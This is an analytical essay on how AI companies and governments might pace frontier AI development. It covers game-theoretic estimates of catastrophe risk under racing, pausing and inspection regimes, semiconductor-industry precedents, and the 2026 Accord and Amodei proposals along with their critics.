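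Even a common rule that delayed the finish by no more than 12 months would lower the risk to 47%, about 40% of the full reduction. These figures depend on the assumption that racing carries a 75% risk. If it carried a 25% risk, the best rule would lower the risk to about 4%, a much smaller gain for several years of delay.

In Gan's model, companies race despite a risk that averages nearly 8% a month, partly because each picks one speed and keeps to it. None can reward a rival for holding back or respond to one that speeds up, so a voluntary pledge fails. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other and can respond, so some of them hold back without a binding rule. Real companies can respond too, but they see each other's research only in part and after a delay.

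### A close follower outside the agreement

The 6% figure depends on nobody outside the rule being close behind. When Gan adds a foreign follower six months back, the follower overtakes the members after about 13.6 months, when they still have more than four years to go. The follower would need only slightly less time, 12 months, if the members stopped completely, because they have nearly stopped already when they spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research.

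To stay ahead until they finish, the members must spend more on capability research. If they keep their usual safety spending, their best option is to spend 2.5% on it, which leaves a 57% risk, more than half of it from the follower. Without any agreement the risk would be 80%, so an agreement among some of the companies still helps a lot, though it can't slow development nearly as much as one that includes everybody.

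An open-weight developer three months behind could leave the members even less time to hold back, perhaps four to six months minus the time they need to restart. If they held back for longer, anyone could download a model as good as theirs, and they would have given up sales without preventing the capability from spreading.

### What happened when chipmakers coordinated

Chipmaking has a precedent for an agreement that restrained the leaders and left out a follower. In 1986 the United States and Japan agreed to end the sale of cheap Japanese memory chips. The US Commerce Department set a minimum American price for each Japanese company's chips based on that company's costs, and Japan's trade ministry pressed the companies to make fewer chips. In 1987 Washington put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods because it judged that Japan had broken the agreement.

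The price floors did not bind Korean companies, and the recovery in prices that followed let Samsung earn back its losses. Recovering demand for memory was partly responsible, but the agreement helped Samsung when the company most needed money. It helped American memory makers less, since most had already left the market.

An agreement to slow AI research would work differently, because the 1986 agreement limited prices but did not restrict technical progress. Samsung had to catch up with leaders that were still advancing, and it could keep learning from them. A follower outside an AI agreement would be chasing leaders that advanced more slowly, but it would have less to learn from them. It could still benefit commercially as Samsung did, because its models would stay competitive for longer while the members held back new models.

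Fourteen American chipmakers also cooperated on research, forming a consortium called SEMATECH in 1987 to improve manufacturing methods, with about $100 million a year from the government. Irwin and Klenow later estimated that its members spent less on research as a result, possibly because they duplicated less of one another's work. So fierce competitors can share some research for years when the law allows it and each expects to gain. AI companies might share safety research on the same terms. But SEMATECH is poor evidence that they would agree to slow down, because its members joined to catch up with Japan.

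The chip industry came closer to setting a common pace with its technology roadmaps. From the early 1990s, American chipmakers published forecasts of when each new generation of chips would arrive and which technical problems had to be solved first. The forecasts became international at the end of the decade. They helped because a new generation needs new lithography machines, materials and testing equipment at about the same time, and no single company makes them all.

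The roadmaps may have sped up the industry. Memory generations had arrived about every three years, whereas Intel introduced a new process every two years from 1999 to 2011. Flamm has argued that coordination through SEMATECH and the roadmaps contributed to the quicker pace. Each company could treat the published date as the date its rivals would meet, and try to beat it. Strong demand for computers and competition between chipmakers also quickened the pace, so it is hard to say how much the roadmaps mattered.

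A schedule for AI could have the same effect if it only listed when companies expected to reach each level of capability. To slow anyone down, it would need a limit that companies could not profit from exceeding, and someone to check that they kept to it.

Antitrust law makes it difficult for companies to arrange such a limit themselves. American courts treat agreements between competitors on prices or output very harshly. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, they judge qualifying research ventures and standards work more leniently, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A promise to improve products more slowly fits neither category well. Gan thinks the law could distinguish limits on research speed from agreements on prices, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Customers might get more computing power for existing models but wait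 longer for better ones, and the model doesn't include prices, so it can't be used to work out whether they would gain overall.

Amodei also writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid much of the legal difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

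### How long a country has to respond

No government can impose a law on both the United States and China. If the two countries agreed to pause, each would have to trust the other or be able to catch it cheating in time to respond.

The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause could last longer. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29% if the leader pauses alone. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months to 2.3%. As before, this assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the other country goes on to finish too, the 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk.

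The response window is the time a country has to respond to a rival's secret advance before losing its position. For a leader, it equals the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. This window shrinks during a pause even if both countries obey the agreement, because a follower that begins cheating later has more chips. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

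Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Suppose each country values the outcomes as follows, before paying for inspections:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing, so the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because the cheater's average result then falls to the 2.5 it would get by keeping its word. With less time to respond, inspectors have to look harder to reach 32%.

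Monitoring also has to be affordable. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it. Gan combines the two requirements in one condition:

ξ ÷ w ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

Here w is the response window in months, C the value of a joint pause, R the value of a race, η the cost of monitoring, and ξ the temptation to cheat, which is 0.383 in this example. The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most monitoring either country will pay for. With Gan's monitoring cost of 27, the two sides are equal when the window is 6.9 months.

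| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months, and even before then it offers less security than a government might want. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating a bad choice, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Catching 90% of attempts within a 12-month window would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what the pause is worth to the countries.

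### What would make an agreement last

The countries can extend the agreement by making the pause more valuable or the inspections cheaper. The next table shows the effect of each change. The middle column gives the shortest catch-up time at which both countries would still cooperate.

| Change to the main example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
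| Both countries do the leader's level of safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| The follower gets 41% of its progress from diffusion instead of 81% | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | 6.9 | Never starts |

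Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. In Gan's simulation, the research reduces risk by about a third. Countries would also have to verify this research, but the extra time is worth having unless verification raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

In the last row, the follower is still six months behind but catches up in 4.4 months, and an agreement is worthwhile only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement worthwhile by lowering that threshold to 3.4 months.

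A larger lead in capability can also help an agreement start. If the follower relied on its own research and had as much computing power as the leader, the leader would need to be at least 11.6 months ahead. The required lead would fall to 7.3 months if the follower had half as much computing power, and to 4.9 months if it had a quarter as much. This gives some support to Anthropic's view that the United States should negotiate from a position of strength.

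But a stronger leader can also make the weaker country less willing to cooperate. In the main example, each country expects to get half of the power from AI if they race. When the leader expects 55%, cooperation ends after 10.8 months, and when it expects 60%, cooperation ends after 2.9 months. The follower has less to protect by keeping the agreement and more to gain by cheating. A lead that gives the leader time to respond to cheating might therefore also make the follower cheat sooner, unless the agreement promises the follower a larger share than it would get from a race.

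If the countries are level, a country that secretly advances immediately takes the lead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't enough to win. In the example, cooperation never starts if a six-month lead is enough to win, but it lasts 12.4 months if winning takes a 12-month lead.

Gan chose the game's values for illustration, and no evidence supports one set over another. The game assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, compared with 80% in the simulation of a full-speed race. When Gan uses the simulation's risks instead, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, a race is so dangerous that the leader would keep waiting even after catching the follower breaking the agreement, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research gradually makes the threat credible, but the shrinking window later ends the agreement.

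Gan's game may also exaggerate what a cheat can do, because it assumes that the follower can secretly run its whole normal research programme. Under Plan A, AI Futures Project expects only about 1.5% of existing chips to stay hidden. By the square-root rule in Gan's model, a country using only those chips would do research at about 12% of its normal speed. That would make the response window much longer, which helps explain how AI Futures Project can propose a five-year pause when Gan's main example lasts only 18.9 months. Limits on making new chips would also help, since the window shrinks only because computing power grows.

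Overtaking a paused leader may not be decisive. In the main simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. A follower benefits from cheating only if it can use a temporary lead to do something important, such as launch a cyberattack that the leader can't answer.

Gan counts only the resources that inspections use up, but inspectors who see enough to verify a pause may also see military secrets or learn where a country is vulnerable. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that this risk is one reason arms control agreements are rare.

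### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Fudenberg and Koh report that it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Such tools could make a large difference if they made inspections cheaper. In Gan's main example, halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months to the agreement.

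Amodei followed in September with a three-step plan. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that others could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

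The first step is the easiest to start, and Anthropic took it without waiting for its rivals. It would also help with hidden progress, the obstacle Fudenberg and Koh identified, if evaluators could share their findings with other companies or a regulator. Reporting only to the company being evaluated would not reassure its rivals.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* uses the phrase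 "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into regulation.

The Accord sets no speed limit and no penalties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. It also leaves audit results private, so companies can't use them to confirm that a rival is slowing down. No Chinese company signed it, although Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models.

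Gan estimates how much such an accord could achieve through safety work alone. If the audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the companies would respond to the lower danger by racing harder. They would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%. Making the Accord's four layers legally binding would not bring the risk down that far, because each company would still choose its own speed. A 54% risk would still be a considerable improvement on 75%, though the model can't show whether the audits would work well.

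The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned of possible antitrust problems with those meetings, even though the Accord does not limit prices, output or speed. An agreement that limited speed would presumably attract more scrutiny.

In his second essay, in November, Amodei outlined a law that would go further. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a complete pause, which he considers neither possible nor desirable.

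Gan simulates a related rule that makes companies do their research with older models. The rule lowers the risk from 75% to 68% when there is no foreign rival, but raises it from 80% to 87% when a follower is racing outside the rule. Amodei's wait is a different rule, and the result might change if safety research gets more productive as models improve. Even so, the result is a reason to combine a domestic speed limit with measures that slow the follower. Amodei supports both, and wants to keep export controls while the United States negotiates with China.

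David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Others had raised a similar objection to pacing in general, that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits. This suspicion has some basis in the models. Gan's common rule maximizes the companies' joint payoff, which leaves out their customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk, both companies also earn more by pacing than by racing. But companies can profit from a rule that makes everyone safer, and in these models they profit largely by avoiding disaster. Whether the rule also shuts out competitors depends on details such as whether it applies only to the largest developers and whether small ones can afford the tests.

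Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on two provisions that would make it harder for the companies to use the law to protect themselves. States could go beyond the federal rules in most areas, and a company that followed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

Critics also worry about China. Trump answered Amodei's first essay by declaring that whoever wins AI, wins. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspections before release and the power to withdraw a dangerous model don't suit software that anyone can download. Developers downloaded China's open-weight Qwen models three billion times in six months.

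Leavy is right that American rules would not bind Qwen's developer, and a slowdown would give Chinese models more time to win users. But download counts show how widely people use a model and are only weak evidence of how quickly its developer could overtake a leader that paused. To estimate that, the United States would need to know how much of China's progress depends on American models and chips.

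The two governments have taken a small step towards cooperation. Around a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help keep an accident from becoming a confrontation, but a pause would also require each country to let inspectors count its chips and examine its training runs.
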